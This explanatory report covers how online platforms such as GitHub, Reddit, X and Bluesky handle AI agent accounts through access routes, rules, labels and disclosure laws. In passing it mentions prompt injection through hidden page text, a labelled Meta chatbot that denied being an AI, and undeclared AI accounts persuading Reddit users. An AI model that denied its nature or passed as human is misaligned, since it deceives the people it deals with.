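# How Online Platforms Detect, Permit and Govern AI Agent Accounts

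## What agent accounts are and how agents reach a platform

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. While a chatbot can describe flights to Lisbon, an agent can also open the airline's site, fill in the dates and book the seat. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism as a loop in which the agent observes its surroundings, the model reasons about the next step and picks an action, a tool carries the action out, and the result feeds into the next decision. Agents that write code, gather research or operate a desktop computer all run on some version of this loop.

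The websites that agents visit, such as shops, forums, code repositories and Wikipedia, were designed for people. They rely on accounts, each of which links a name to a history, a set of permissions and, ideally, someone responsible for its actions. An agent account is a platform account whose actions are mainly chosen by an AI agent, whether the agent or a person opened it. The operator is the person or company that starts and directs the agent, and the agent developer is the company or project that makes the software. When someone asks Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, to book a hotel, that person is the operator and Meta is the developer. A platform that has a complaint about an agent may have trouble identifying its operator or developer.

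### One request, four routes

Suppose the owner of a bicycle with a squealing brake wants a summary of the advice in a long hobby forum thread about that model, and an answer to a follow-up question. Software could do this in four ways, and the forum's server would record something different each time.

The oldest way to reach a platform is with a crawler, a program that automatically fetches many pages, without an account, to index or copy them. When the owner asks a chatbot about the brake, the chatbot either uses a copy of the thread that its developer's crawler took earlier or sends a program to fetch the page right then. The forum's server logs the time of each request, the page, the IP address (the number that identifies the network connection) and technical details such as the user-agent string, the name a browser or program gives itself. OpenAI's training crawler uses the name GPTBot,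 and Perplexity's on-demand fetcher uses Perplexity-User. Anyone can copy these names, so some developers also publish the IP addresses they use, and a site can check a request's address against them.

The forum can use a robots.txt file to list which crawlers may fetch which pages. Crawlers can ignore the file, and Kang and colleagues cite recent research documenting that language-model crawlers often do. The file works best when each crawler has a single purpose. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon each run separately named bots for collecting training data, indexing pages for search and retrieving pages on a user's request, so a site can refuse one and admit the others. Google offers no such choice, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear from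 Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than 20% of the web. A crawler only reads pages, so it can't post the owner's follow-up question.

A program can post through a platform's official interface for programs (API). The operator registers, accepts the terms of service and receives a key, a secret string sent with every request. The bot requests the thread by its number, receives the bare text and submits its question the same way. The forum can link each request to a key, cap the requests per hour or cancel the key. It can't tell who composed the question, because a fixed script and a language model send identical requests. Agents already use this route heavily. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites the payments company Stripe, which attributes to agents 70% of the commands used to fetch data through its interface.

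The owner, already a member of the forum, can instead hand the job to a browsing agent, which uses websites through a real browser, clicking and typing as a person would. The agent opens the thread in the owner's browser, scrolls, and types the question into the reply box. The server receives the owner's session cookie (the token a site issues at login to recognise the browser afterwards), an ordinary Chrome user-agent string and the owner's home IP address. In the server log, this looks like a known member returning to ask about brakes. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven browsing agents on a mock website where each had to book a flight, shop and write a forum post. All seven completed all three tasks, mostly within three minutes.

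Finally, the agent can have its own account. The agent or its operator signs up with an email address, and the question appears under a new name. If the agent declares itself, the forum can label, limit or suspend the account without locking a person out. If it doesn't, it looks like any other new user, with no history to compare against. Free trials, signup credits and referral bonuses, which Search Engine Journal identifies as exposed to agents, make sense only when a new account usually means a new customer.

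These routes do not always determine whether an account is an agent account. An account that an agent borrows for one question about brakes is still a person's account, but it becomes an agent account if the agent posts from it all day while the owner sleeps, even though its visible status stays the same. A bot that posts the weather from a fixed script is automated but does not involve an AI agent. Older rules assumed crawlers that identify themselves and people who arrive one at a time, as Search Engine Journal observes. An undeclared agent, which does not tell the platform it is automated, fits neither category. A rule for such agents therefore has to describe conduct, which puts it in the terms of service.

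### Where the browser runs and what the agent reads

Some browsing agents run on the user's computer, either as an extension to an existing browser, like Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, or as a separate browser with a built-in agent, like Perplexity's Comet. Their requests come from a home or office network, and many of them are built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that platforms cannot use IP address and user-agent string to tell these agents from people.

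Other agents run in the developer's cloud. Muse uses a browser on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre. DataDome, a bot-detection firm, sampled Muse's traffic and found that 99.3% of requests came from cloud networks, Pogorelec reports. A cloud address makes it easier for a site to suspect automation but harder to identify the customer. The site deals with an intermediary instead of the user, which is the problem that Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) sets out to define. Blocking these networks is also imprecise, since a great many customers may share them.

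Agents also differ in how they read a page. Some, such as the open-source agent Browser Use, parse the page's code, the structured tree of text, links and buttons that the browser builds. Others, including OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents from Anthropic and Google, use screenshots to choose where to click. A few read the accessibility tree, a compact outline of labelled buttons and text boxes, and hybrids combine code with images. Kang and colleagues show why the difference matters with the example of a button below the visible part of the page. A screenshot agent has to scroll and take another screenshot before it can press the button, while an agent that reads code may detect it from the start.

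An agent that reads a page's code may take in text that human visitors don't see. A malicious page can exploit this by planting instructions for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Agents may also miss rules that a platform wants them to notice. If the rules appear in an image, an agent that works from screenshots may be able to read them, while one that reads only code may not.

### How much of the traffic is automated

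In March 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, predicted that bots would not account for more than half of web traffic until the end of 2027. On June 3 he announced that they already did, and Osmonbekov puts their share at 57.5% of webpage requests. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), dated September 30, still put automated traffic at more than half, with AI agents the fastest-growing part.

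Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*, the company's public dashboard, defines the figure as bots' share of HTTP requests for HTML pages, meaning the page document itself. A person's browser also fetches the page's images, scripts and style files, each as a separate request, while many bots fetch only the document. That is probably why TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on the same dashboard, puts bots at only 35.5% of web requests in the third quarter. The headline number has also fluctuated within days. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) put it at about 56%, after a peak of 62% within the previous week.

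The date when bots overtook people is even less certain. Thales, another security firm, places it in 2023. Search Engine Journal reported that, in Cloudflare's own data, people began 2025 seven percentage points behind non-AI bots alone. Unless Cloudflare has since changed its method, bots of all kinds must have been ahead well over a year before Prince's announcement. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, Rynne Whitnah, who works on AI at IBM, calls the change "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one." Whitnah says that scrapers and search indexers have long outnumbered people, and that cached copies of pages hide some human visits from the count.

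Most of these bots are not agents. Weiss and colleagues write that "agent traffic" has passed 50%, but that figure covers every non-human request. DataDome also uses "AI agent" loosely. It counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, up 41.5% on the previous quarter, but half of them came from two Meta crawlers. Requests from browsing agents rose from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September, which is still less than 1% of an average month's total.

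Agent traffic has kept rising. Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, summarises data from HUMAN Security, which also sells bot detection. In October, agent traffic on the sites it protects was 2.6 times its September level and roughly eight times its August level. Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of the requests, and Muse alone sent 59%. Product and search pages received 85% of requests and checkout pages 1.9%, although the number of checkout requests roughly doubled in a month.

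Nearly all of these numbers come from companies that sell tools for detecting, blocking or charging bots, and large, growing figures help them sell those tools. On an earnings call in August, Cloudflare's finance chief predicted 1,000 times more traffic from bots than from people, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026). Each firm also sees only its own customers' sites. Agents that pass for people are missed, which lowers the counts. DataDome's and HUMAN's figures for Muse's share cover different periods and can't be compared. The firms agree that agent traffic is growing, and they are probably right, since Meta says more than 10 million people in the US and Canada have set up a Muse agent. But they all count requests. A forum moderator would rather know how many accounts have an agent behind them, which can't be worked out from request counts.

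### What each side wants

Users want agents to do tedious tasks for them, such as comparing ten pairs of shoes, filling in a form or finding one answer in a 400-post thread. Because they are allowed to do these tasks by hand, they see little reason why their software shouldn't be allowed to do them. But when the same people use platforms as readers, buyers and members, they may want to know whether a reviewer or a stranger in a thread is a person.

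Platforms are ambivalent about agents. Advertising, sales funnels and page statistics assume a human visitor, and Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic has dropped by as much as 40% in under a year in some heavily crawled categories. But an agent may also be buying on a customer's behalf. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov that no business owner will want to be cut off from a new customer segment, and listed Visa, Stripe and DoorDash among the companies that have built command-line tools for agents. About a quarter of developers now design their official interfaces mainly for agents, and more than half of that group worry about agents gaining unauthorised access. If Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) is right about its customers, site owners want to see personal agents and control what they may do.

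Agent developers want their product to work wherever its users go, and an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Developers can also argue that software acting for a customer should be treated like the customer, a question central to Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over Comet. But a site that can't recognise a well-behaved agent may treat it like a scalper's bot, so a developer with a reputation to protect has some reason to make its agent recognisable.

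Volunteer communities, such as Wikipedia's editors and the maintainers of open-source software, have no sales to gain. Automated visits raise their server costs, and volunteers spend their free time checking automated contributions. Many of these communities would welcome good work from any source if someone understands it and will answer questions about it. Some of their own members use agents, so the dispute is among members as well as with outsiders.

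A platform has to write rules on what agents may do and decide whether automated accounts must carry a label. Labels and names are easy to fake, so it also needs a way to verify which agent is connecting. It has to give the agents it recognises a permitted way in, through an official interface or a user's delegated permission, perhaps for a fee. Other agents will not declare themselves, so the platform has to detect them without shutting out people, or else check that a person stands behind each account. If volunteers run the site, it also has to protect their servers and reviewing time. When an operator or developer knowingly ignores these rules and controls, the platform can go to court.

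## Writing the rules: what platforms forbid, permit and require

Platforms rarely keep their rules for agents in one place. GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, puts them in the terms of service that every account holder accepts. X, formerly Twitter, spreads them over a help page, a policy, a guide and a changelog for developers, and these don't fully agree. Reddit, a collection of forums that volunteers moderate, announces many of its rules in staff posts. GitHub promises 30 days' notice of material changes to its terms, while X's *Developer Policy* allows X to change the policy without notice.

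Most platforms combine several of the rules below.

| Type of rule | Platforms | What the operator has to do | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a person may open an account | GitHub, Reddit | Sign up personally and answer for the account | It covers the signup, not what happens afterwards |
| Registered bots allowed | Reddit, X | Declare the bot and accept a label | Spammers don't declare themselves |
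| Official interface only | X; Reddit is moving bots to its own app platform | Send all automated activity through the platform's own channel | A browsing agent looks like its user |
| Prior approval | X, for AI-written replies | Describe the use and wait for consent | The platform can't see who wrote a reply |
| Logged-out pages only | Amazon | Identify the agent and keep it out of customer accounts | A customer can log in and hand over the browser |
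| Agents only | Moltbook | Post through an agent | The operator can dictate the post |

### A person has to open the account

GitHub's current terms, which took effect on April 27, 2026, state that "You must be a human to create an Account" and forbid accounts registered by bots. They permit machine accounts, which may only perform automated tasks. An individual must set up the machine account, accept the terms on its behalf and provide a valid email address. Several people may direct it, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions." Each person may have one free machine account in addition to a free personal one. Reddit similarly lets a person run one labelled automated account but forbids creating accounts by automated or agentic means.

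The main argument for this rule is liability. Software can't be a party to a contract, so if an agent bothers many projects overnight, GitHub needs someone who agreed to the terms and can be held to them. The limit on free accounts also makes it more expensive to run a large number of agents. But GitHub may have little more than an email address for the person responsible, since most users don't have to give a real name.

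The rules are a modest burden for honest operators. A programmer who runs three agents for three projects has to pay for extra accounts or run all three under one name, which makes it hard for the people receiving their work to tell them apart. An agent that is setting up a new project by itself has to stop at the signup page and wait for its operator.

The signup rule's main weakness is that it applies only when the account is created. A person can open an account and then hand the password to an agent without breaking the rule. GitHub's account terms define machine accounts but don't require automated work to go through them. They also make users responsible for all activity under their own accounts. Someone who lets an agent submit code from a personal account therefore seems to be within the account rules and fully responsible for the result. That may be deliberate, but it means that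 a "human" account on GitHub is one a human is responsible for, not necessarily one a human operates.

### Registering the bot

Reddit's rules use the word "app" for bots, AI agents and other non-human accounts. A script that posts football scores and a language model that discusses them therefore fall under the same rule, and Reddit doesn't have to tell them apart. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, developers can register apps built on Reddit's own platform and other compliant automated accounts, which then carry an [App] label. Reddit also wants people to keep automation and personal use in separate accounts.

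X's developer guide requires bots to switch on an "Automated" profile label, state in the profile who operates them, and link to an account that a person manages. A bot must also stop if a user tells it to.

Spammers will ignore a registration rule, but the rule makes it easier for platforms to act against them. Without it, a platform that suspects a bot has to show that the bot did something wrong, such as posting spam or manipulating votes. Once registration is compulsory, the platform still has to detect the bot, but hiding the automation is itself an offence. Social Media Today reports that unlabelled bot accounts that Reddit detects face restrictions and possibly bans.

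Registration requires some paperwork and some loss of privacy, although X's example of a suitable notice names only an account handle, so an operator who uses a pseudonym can probably comply. It works badly for people who delegate only occasionally. Someone who writes their own comments in the morning and has a browsing agent answer replies in the afternoon is neither an app nor quite an ordinary user. Opening a second account for the agent would satisfy Reddit, but the appeal of a browsing agent is that it works in the account its user already has. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, had these users in mind when he included "automation (hi, web agents)" among the signs that might lead Reddit to ask an account to confirm there is a person behind it.

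### Official interface only

X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, forbid automation that bypasses the official interface, "such as scripting the X website." Under the rules, these techniques "may result in the permanent suspension of your account," but the developer guide lists a permanent ban as the consequence, without the "may." The two texts leave unclear how much discretion X means to use.

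Besides capping or cancelling keys, X can remove actions from its official API. X's *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of its developer changelog, records two such changes. In August 2025 X removed liking and following from the free tier, citing platform manipulation and fake engagement. In April 2026 it removed follows, likes and quote posts from every tier that developers can buy without a contract. However, X can't remove the like button from its website for browsing agents while keeping it for people.

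As worded, the ban also covers someone who asks a browsing agent to post a single reply from their own account. X makes no exception for small or occasional use, and it tells users that they are "ultimately responsible" for what happens in their accounts, including what third-party applications do there. The user therefore risks losing an account that may be fifteen years old, a risk the company that built the agent does not share if it has no account on X.

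Reddit is closing much of its official route for automated access. In August 2026 a staff member wrote that the company would "continue to support limited public API access." By September 30 Reddit had set an end date, and *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) gives the schedule. Reddit takes no new requests for access after October 31. On January 12, 2027 it starts to cut off apps whose developers haven't registered or answered its messages, and in March it closes public access for the rest. Bots, moderation tools and research projects have to move to Devvit, Reddit's own app platform, or sign an agreement. About 14,000 apps were registering. Reddit also set November 13 as the last day for its RSS feeds, which let a program check a page for new items without logging in.

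Reddit's stated reason for ending the feeds is that they had become a common means of "large-scale scraping and automated abuse." That is plausible, since scrapers can use a feed that needs no login as easily as readers can. Moderators who relied on feeds for alerts can get them through the chat services Discord and Slack instead, but Reddit acknowledges that for everyone else "there is no replacement." Rijo also asks whether Devvit can absorb years of moderation code written in Python. Moderators' bots help remove spam, so a migration that goes wrong could leave some communities with more of it. The announcement to moderators drew 751 comments in four days.

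A less charitable reading is that Reddit mainly wants to control and earn money from access to what its users wrote. Huffman gave Axios three reasons for the company's tightening in late October: a better experience for users, a stronger advertising business and less scraping. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, finds two of them believable. Heer points out that AI companies have already scraped whatever they could reach, and that Reddit will not pay the people whose posts it now guards. Both readings can be right, since Reddit could have a real scraping problem and also want to be paid for access.

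GitHub lets companies automatically collect its public content to train commercial AI, but a company that does so gives up its right to stop GitHub from collecting public content from that company's services. The clause exempts academic research and any company with fewer than 700 million monthly users, so it applies to only a few very large companies.

A rule that restricts automation to a platform's official interface, however strict, constrains only operators who use that interface or fear the penalty for avoiding it. Each feature the platform removes from the interface makes browsing agents a little more attractive. If the platform closes the interface, it loses the only channel in which automated activity is tied to a key.

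### Approval and invitation

X allows many kinds of automated posting. An account may publish weather, news or share prices on a schedule, and an operator may run a separate account for each city that the Hubble telescope passes over. X forbids automated likes, automated posts about trending topics, and posting the same text from several accounts. Its rules for automated replies are stricter, because a reply reaches someone who may not have asked for it.

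Developers must describe their planned use in writing before they get access to X's interface. The description is binding, and they need approval before doing anything substantially different. An operator whose bot writes replies with AI also needs "prior written and explicit approval" for that bot. X doesn't explain the extra requirement, but the reason is probably that it can use a written description to predict nearly everything a weather bot will post but very little of what a chatbot will post, so it vets the chatbot's operator instead.

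The *Automation rules* give no criteria for approval and no deadline for an answer. Large customers can ask a dedicated contact, while hobbyists file a request through the developer portal. X has also created one role specifically for AI systems. Since July 2025, those it approves have been able to submit Community Notes, the user-written corrections that appear beneath posts.

X can't tell when an operator has skipped approval, because a model and a fixed script send identical requests. On February 23, 2026, X added a limit that avoids this problem. According to a changelog entry about spam generated by language models, a program may now reply to a post only if the original poster has mentioned the program's account or quoted one of its posts. X's servers can check this without evaluating the text of the reply.

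The limit was meant to stop fake Elon Musk accounts, cryptocurrency spam and chatbots that answered popular posts within seconds (Cubbins, 2026). Nikita Bier, X's head of product, called the campaign "Operation Kill the bots" and described the limit as its first step, to "close the front door." A day after the change, Cubbins predicted that the old scripts would "completely fail," but gave no figures. The prediction is probably right for programs that use the interface without a contract. Spam on X may not have fallen, though, because the limit doesn't affect replies that a program types into the website.

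The restriction on replies also exempts X's biggest customers, those on Enterprise plans, along with apps that X classes as public utilities. This is partly sensible, since X knows who its enterprise customers are and can hold them to a contract. According to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026), most commercial services need an Enterprise plan anyway, and the cheaper tiers are for hobbyists, prototypes and apps with few users. Still, the restriction falls on the customers who pay least, and an unsolicited reply from a large company is just as unwelcome.

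X's limit on replies sent through other companies' software also affects people who don't run bots. Ordinal, which makes software for writing and scheduling posts, had to explain to its customers why they could no longer comment from some of their accounts. Those accounts can now comment through Ordinal only on their own posts and on posts that tag or quote them. A marketing manager who types a reply to a stranger in Ordinal gets an error, but can post the same words on X's website. Because the limit depends on how a reply is sent, it blocks some replies written by people and misses automated replies sent through the website.

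X's documents are also out of date. The *Automation rules* still encourage developers to run campaigns that reply automatically to people who "engage with" their content, and still count a repost as possible consent to a reply. On cheaper plans, however, the interface blocks replies to people who have only reposted. The rules also permit automated quote posts, which the interface stopped offering to developers on those plans in April.

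### Acting in someone else's account

A large share of agents will work for people who already have accounts, and X's *Automation rules* cover these agents too. Many services ask users to click a button that connects their X account to an outside app. In addition to that click, the developer must describe the kinds of automated action that will follow, get the user's express consent to them, and stop as soon as the user opts out. If the app's purpose changes substantially, the developer must ask again.

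The *Developer Policy* appears to set a stricter standard for posts. A service that lets people post to X must show them "exactly what will be published" before publishing it. A scheduling tool can do this easily, but an agent that writes and sends its own posts would need a person to look over each one, and consent to a general kind of post would not be enough. It is unclear from the two texts which standard applies to an agent with standing permission to post. A cautious developer would show the user each post, which would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

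### Logged-out agents and agents-only forums

Shops have different worries from forums because their logged-in pages hold addresses, payment cards and order histories, and a mistake there can cost somebody money. Amazon's rules require agents to identify themselves and keep out of logged-in pages. An agent can therefore compare prices but can't place orders from the customer's account, which is the most useful thing a shopping agent could do. The rule is also hard to apply when an agent works in a browser where the customer has already logged in, because the customer has every right to be on that page. It is for the courts to decide whether the customer's permission is enough without Amazon's.

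Moltbook, which Fortune calls "the Reddit for bots," reverses the usual rule by letting agents post but not people. This makes sense for a forum meant to show how agents behave among themselves, but it has the same loophole as a people-only rule. An operator can write a post and tell an agent to submit it word for word, and the submission is identical to one the agent composed. Fortune reported in a headline that Moltbook's agents were starting their own religion and plotting to overthrow humans. Some of that may have been the agents' own doing and some their operators', and a rule about who may post can't separate the two.

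### One agent on five platforms

Suppose a cyclist runs an agent that posts a summary of the city's road closures every morning and answers questions about them.

On X, the cyclist applies for a developer account, describes both functions, labels the bot and names its operator in the profile. X then allows the summary, provided the cyclist is entitled to republish the information. The answers need X's written approval, and the agent may reply only to people who mention or quote it, once per interaction. If a stranger complains about a closed bridge without mentioning or quoting the agent, it may not offer a detour. X also charges by the post. At the prices it set in April 2026, a daily summary costs about $5.50 a year, or $73 with a link to the council's notice, which would let readers check the summary. Ten answers a day would add $36.50 a year.

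Reddit treats the agent as an app, so the cyclist has to register it, and it will carry a label. Reddit planned to stop taking new requests to use its public interface after October 31, so a newcomer has to build on Devvit or negotiate an agreement. If the agent was already running, the cyclist has until January 12 to register it and until March to move it. The moderators of the city's forum can still refuse it.

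On GitHub, the equivalent of the cyclist's road-closure agent might summarise each day's new bug reports in a software project and answer contributors' questions. The cyclist can open a machine account, accept the terms for it and start the same afternoon. The account terms don't require approval or a label, or limit whom the agent may answer, though the people who run the project may have their own views on this.

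Amazon has no place for a daily bulletin. An agent that identifies itself and stays logged out could collect bicycle lamp prices there and post a summary elsewhere. It could not answer another shopper's question from the cyclist's account. Moltbook allows the agent to do everything, but if it gets a closure wrong, the cyclist can't post the correction personally and has to have the agent do it.

Suppose the cyclist instead tells a browsing agent to post the same summaries and answers from the cyclist's own accounts. On X, that risks permanent suspension. Reddit may ask the cyclist to confirm that a person is behind the account, which the cyclist could truthfully do. On GitHub, the cyclist is responsible for whatever the agent posts, as with the machine account. On Amazon, the agent breaks the rules as soon as it opens a logged-in page. The quality of the summaries would not change, but readers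 would no longer see the label.

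## Labelling agent accounts and disclosing automation

An automation label tells other users that an account is automated, which helps them decide whether to reply to it, how far to trust its recommendations and whether to mute it. Few could tell from the posts alone. *AB 410* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill about bots, cites a 1,000-person study in which most participants could not tell a bot's social media posts from a person's. That study dates from 2024, and language models write better now.

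### Who applies the label and what it names

Mastodon, a network of independently run social media servers, lets account holders label their accounts as automated by ticking a box in their profile settings. Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?*, a user guide page, calls this polite but doesn't describe it as a duty. Each server can set stricter rules. Hachyderm's *Bot and Post Automation* makes ticking the box compulsory on that server so that people can opt out of seeing bot posts.

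Bluesky, a social network with more than 43 million users, introduced a similar voluntary label in March 2026. The label appears on the profile and on each post, according to Bluesky Directory (2026), a newsletter about the network. Bluesky also allows labels that the account holder didn't choose. AT Protocol's *Labels*, part of the documentation for the technical standard beneath Bluesky, describes a label as a short value with a source and a subject, and the source need not be the account itself. A volunteer who thinks an account is automated can therefore label it as such. This allows bots to be labelled even if their operators would never do so, but volunteers can also mislabel a person's account as automated.

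Reddit labels automated accounts that developers register or that it detects itself. Steve Huffman announced the scheme on March 25, 2026, in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)," according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). The [App] label has appeared on profiles since March 31, and Help Net Security describes two tiers. Apps built on Reddit's own platform are labelled "Developer Platform App," and other registered or detected automated accounts are labelled "App." Reddit notified the accounts it had already identified and told developers they might receive a bounty if they registered by the end of June and moved their bots to its platform. The tiers help Reddit more than they help readers, because they show whether an app was built on Reddit's platform but not who runs it or why.

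X requires bots to identify their operators, and its automated account label does this by showing the operator's own account. Once an operator switches the label on, it appears under the profile name and handle and sometimes on posts too, according to X's *About automated account labels*. The idea dates to 2021, when the company was still Twitter. In Twitter's *The secret world of good bots*, an employee hypothesised, based on preliminary research, that people would trust bots more if they knew who owned them.

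X also has a newer kind of bot account whose label is hard to avoid. A developer's project creates the account, which has no password or login, and the bot can act only with a secret token. X labels every such account "Automated by @owner", so the operator doesn't have to declare the automation. The label depends on the account being created as a bot, so it doesn't cover an ordinary account that an agent takes over later.

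The labels on all four networks refer to automation but do not mention AI, so a script that posts train delays is labelled the same way as a language model that gives advice on back pain. Readers may reasonably want to know which they are reading, because a model can invent a treatment, while a script can be wrong only in ways its author allowed for.

A label also does not show whether an account is useful. The blog of astral100, a self-declared AI agent that studies bots on Bluesky and carries the label itself, describes a correctly labelled account called Curation Lab. It searched for art hashtags and posted a template critique every two minutes. It suggested more dramatic lighting for Gisèle Freund's portrait of Frida Kahlo. Its website sold passes to a collection of digital tokens. The label let artists recognise the account as a bot, but they still had to deal with its posts.

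### Labels on accounts and labels on content

There are many more rules for content labels, which describe how a particular text, picture or video was made, than for account labels, which describe who or what usually does the posting. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media policies, found 18 platforms with rules or principles on disclosing or labelling AI-made material. Six, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, focus mainly on realistic media that could mislead viewers. Three platforms for creative work, DeviantArt, Medium and Pixiv, focus more on authorship. Two others, Behance and Flickr, only encourage disclosure.

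Content labels and account labels apply to different cases. A person who posts an AI-generated picture of a flood may need a content label but no account label, while an agent that reposts photographs taken by people needs only an account label. Reddit has chosen to label only accounts. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* reports that Reddit accepts that people will use AI to write their posts and doesn't plan to act on that for now, relying on votes and moderators to deal with bad posts whatever their origin.

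In November 2026, X was testing an automated system that looks for posts AI may have helped to make and labels them with an explanation of how AI was used. Michael O'Herlihy, X's head of brand safety, showed examples at an industry event in New York. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, writes that the extra detail should make it easier for creators to contest a label, and that X can train the system on their objections. Hutchinson also warns about false positives. A photographer whose real picture gets an AI label may lose reposts before X corrects it. Because the labels apply to individual posts, they don't show readers whether an account belongs to an agent or to someone who used an image generator once.

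### What the law requires

California's bot law, which has applied since July 2019, is narrower than its reputation suggests. Section 17940 of the California Business & Professions Code defines a bot as an automated online account for which a person produces none, or almost none, of the activity. Section 17941 forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California only if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity, does so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message, and is trying to bring about a sale or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable under the section.

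Most agent accounts fall outside this statute. The cyclist's road-closure bot, for example, doesn't sell or campaign for anything. An agent that poses as a keen cyclist to recommend its operator's lamps comes closer to being covered, but if everything it says about the lamps is true, the operator could argue that it deceived nobody about the content. The statute probably doesn't cover an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit either. As Social Media Today recounts, they had undeclared AI accounts argue with users about divisive topics and reported in April 2025 that the bots changed more minds than people did. The users were furious. But the bots weren't selling anything, and arguing about a divisive topic is not necessarily an attempt to sway a vote.

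The statute's ban covers conduct "online," on any public-facing site. The statute also defines an "online platform" as a site with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, but that term matters only in a later clause, under which the chapter places no duty on the companies providing such platforms. X and Reddit can therefore host undeclared bots without breaking this law, and the labels they use are voluntary.

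Assembly member Lori Wilson's bill, AB 410, would have removed most of these limits. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), the amended version would have required a bot to disclose that it was a bot in its first message, answer truthfully if asked, and not otherwise mislead people about its identity. The user's motives would no longer have mattered. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 for each violation, whereas the existing chapter contains no penalty of its own. The bill would also have removed the clause relieving platforms of any duty. The Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2, but a Senate committee held it on August 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). A summary attached to a different California law in September 2026 still describes the old intent test as current law.

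The duty to answer truthfully deals with a gap in labelling, which is that a labelled account can still deny being an AI. The Senate committee's analysis quotes WIRED's tests of Meta's celebrity-styled chatbots, which carried the words "AI by Meta" and a disclaimer. When a reporter asked one of them whether it was an AI, it replied: "No AI here, just good ol' fashioned culinary love." Meta's defence was that the label was there all along. That is true, but users still had to choose between believing the label and believing the chatbot.

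California's AB 1609, signed on September 28, bars businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a business must clearly disclose the chatbot if a reasonable person would probably be misled, and must do so "in the medium in which" the chatbot deals with the customer. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law would seem to cover a large airline whose agent answers complaints on X from customers who live in California. A label that appears only on the airline's profile might not be enough, because customers meet the agent in the replies. The law does not cover smaller businesses or agents that belong to customers.

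Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these rules. Since August 2, 2026, providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people have had to design them so that those people are informed, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI system. The duty applies even if no one intends to deceive, but not where the AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The provider is usually the company that builds the agent, so the main duty falls on that company rather than on the person who sends the agent to a forum. Separate duties cover content and apply to those who use AI to publish deepfakes or, in some cases, text on matters of public interest.

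Whether Article 50 covers a browsing agent depends on the meaning of "interact directly." A customer service bot clearly interacts directly with people. A shopping agent that fills in forms interacts directly with its own user, who knows it is software. If the same agent messages a marketplace seller to negotiate a price, the seller is unknowingly talking to an AI system, and the rule's purpose seems to apply. But the developer might argue that the agent is intended to operate websites and that conversations with strangers are incidental.

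### What developers disclose, and what disclosure costs

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues compiled from public documentation and correspondence with developers, examined 30 prominent agents and found that most had no documented practice of telling users or third parties that they were AI. This is weaker evidence than a test, since an agent might identify itself without its developer documenting it. The index also predates Article 50's start date and agents such as Muse.

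Companies have a commercial reason not to disclose that an agent is automated. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation began reduced purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence had not changed.

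Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect outside sales. Participants played a repeated cooperation game against a person or a bot, and the researchers did not always tell them the truth about which it was. Bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but only when the participants believed they were playing a person.

Both experiments predate the current generation of models, and people who now talk to chatbots every day may mind less. Both also made the disclosure hard to miss. A small grey tag on a profile that most readers never open would probably reduce an operator's sales less, but it would also inform fewer people. A platform that wants effective labels should expect operators to lose some sales. Neither experiment tested Twitter's more hopeful idea that naming a responsible owner would make people trust a bot more.

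### If only honest operators label

Anyone who profits from passing as human has good reason not to label their account as automated. The limited evidence from Bluesky fits this. Over two weeks, a volunteer asked several undeclared bot accounts to add the label. According to astral100, one complied within hours, another went on posting about 142 replies a day without a label, and a third, an invented woman with more than 5,000 followers who posted about progressive politics, didn't comply either. Elsewhere, astral100 estimates that roughly 59% of Bluesky agents use the label, but it doesn't explain how it counted them, and the count can only include agents that somebody has noticed. It also says it has an interest in the matter, because it is developing a tool that labels bots by their behaviour.

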